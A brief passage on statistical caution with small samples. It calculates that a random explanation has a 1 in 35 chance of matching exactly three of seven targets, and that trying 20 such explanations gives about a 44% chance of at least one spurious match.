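With so few cases, a neat pattern could easily be luck. If three of seven targets held, an explanation that applies to three of the seven at random has a 1 in 35 chance of matching exactly those three. A researcher who tried 20 such unrelated explanations would have about a 44% chance of finding at least one exact match.
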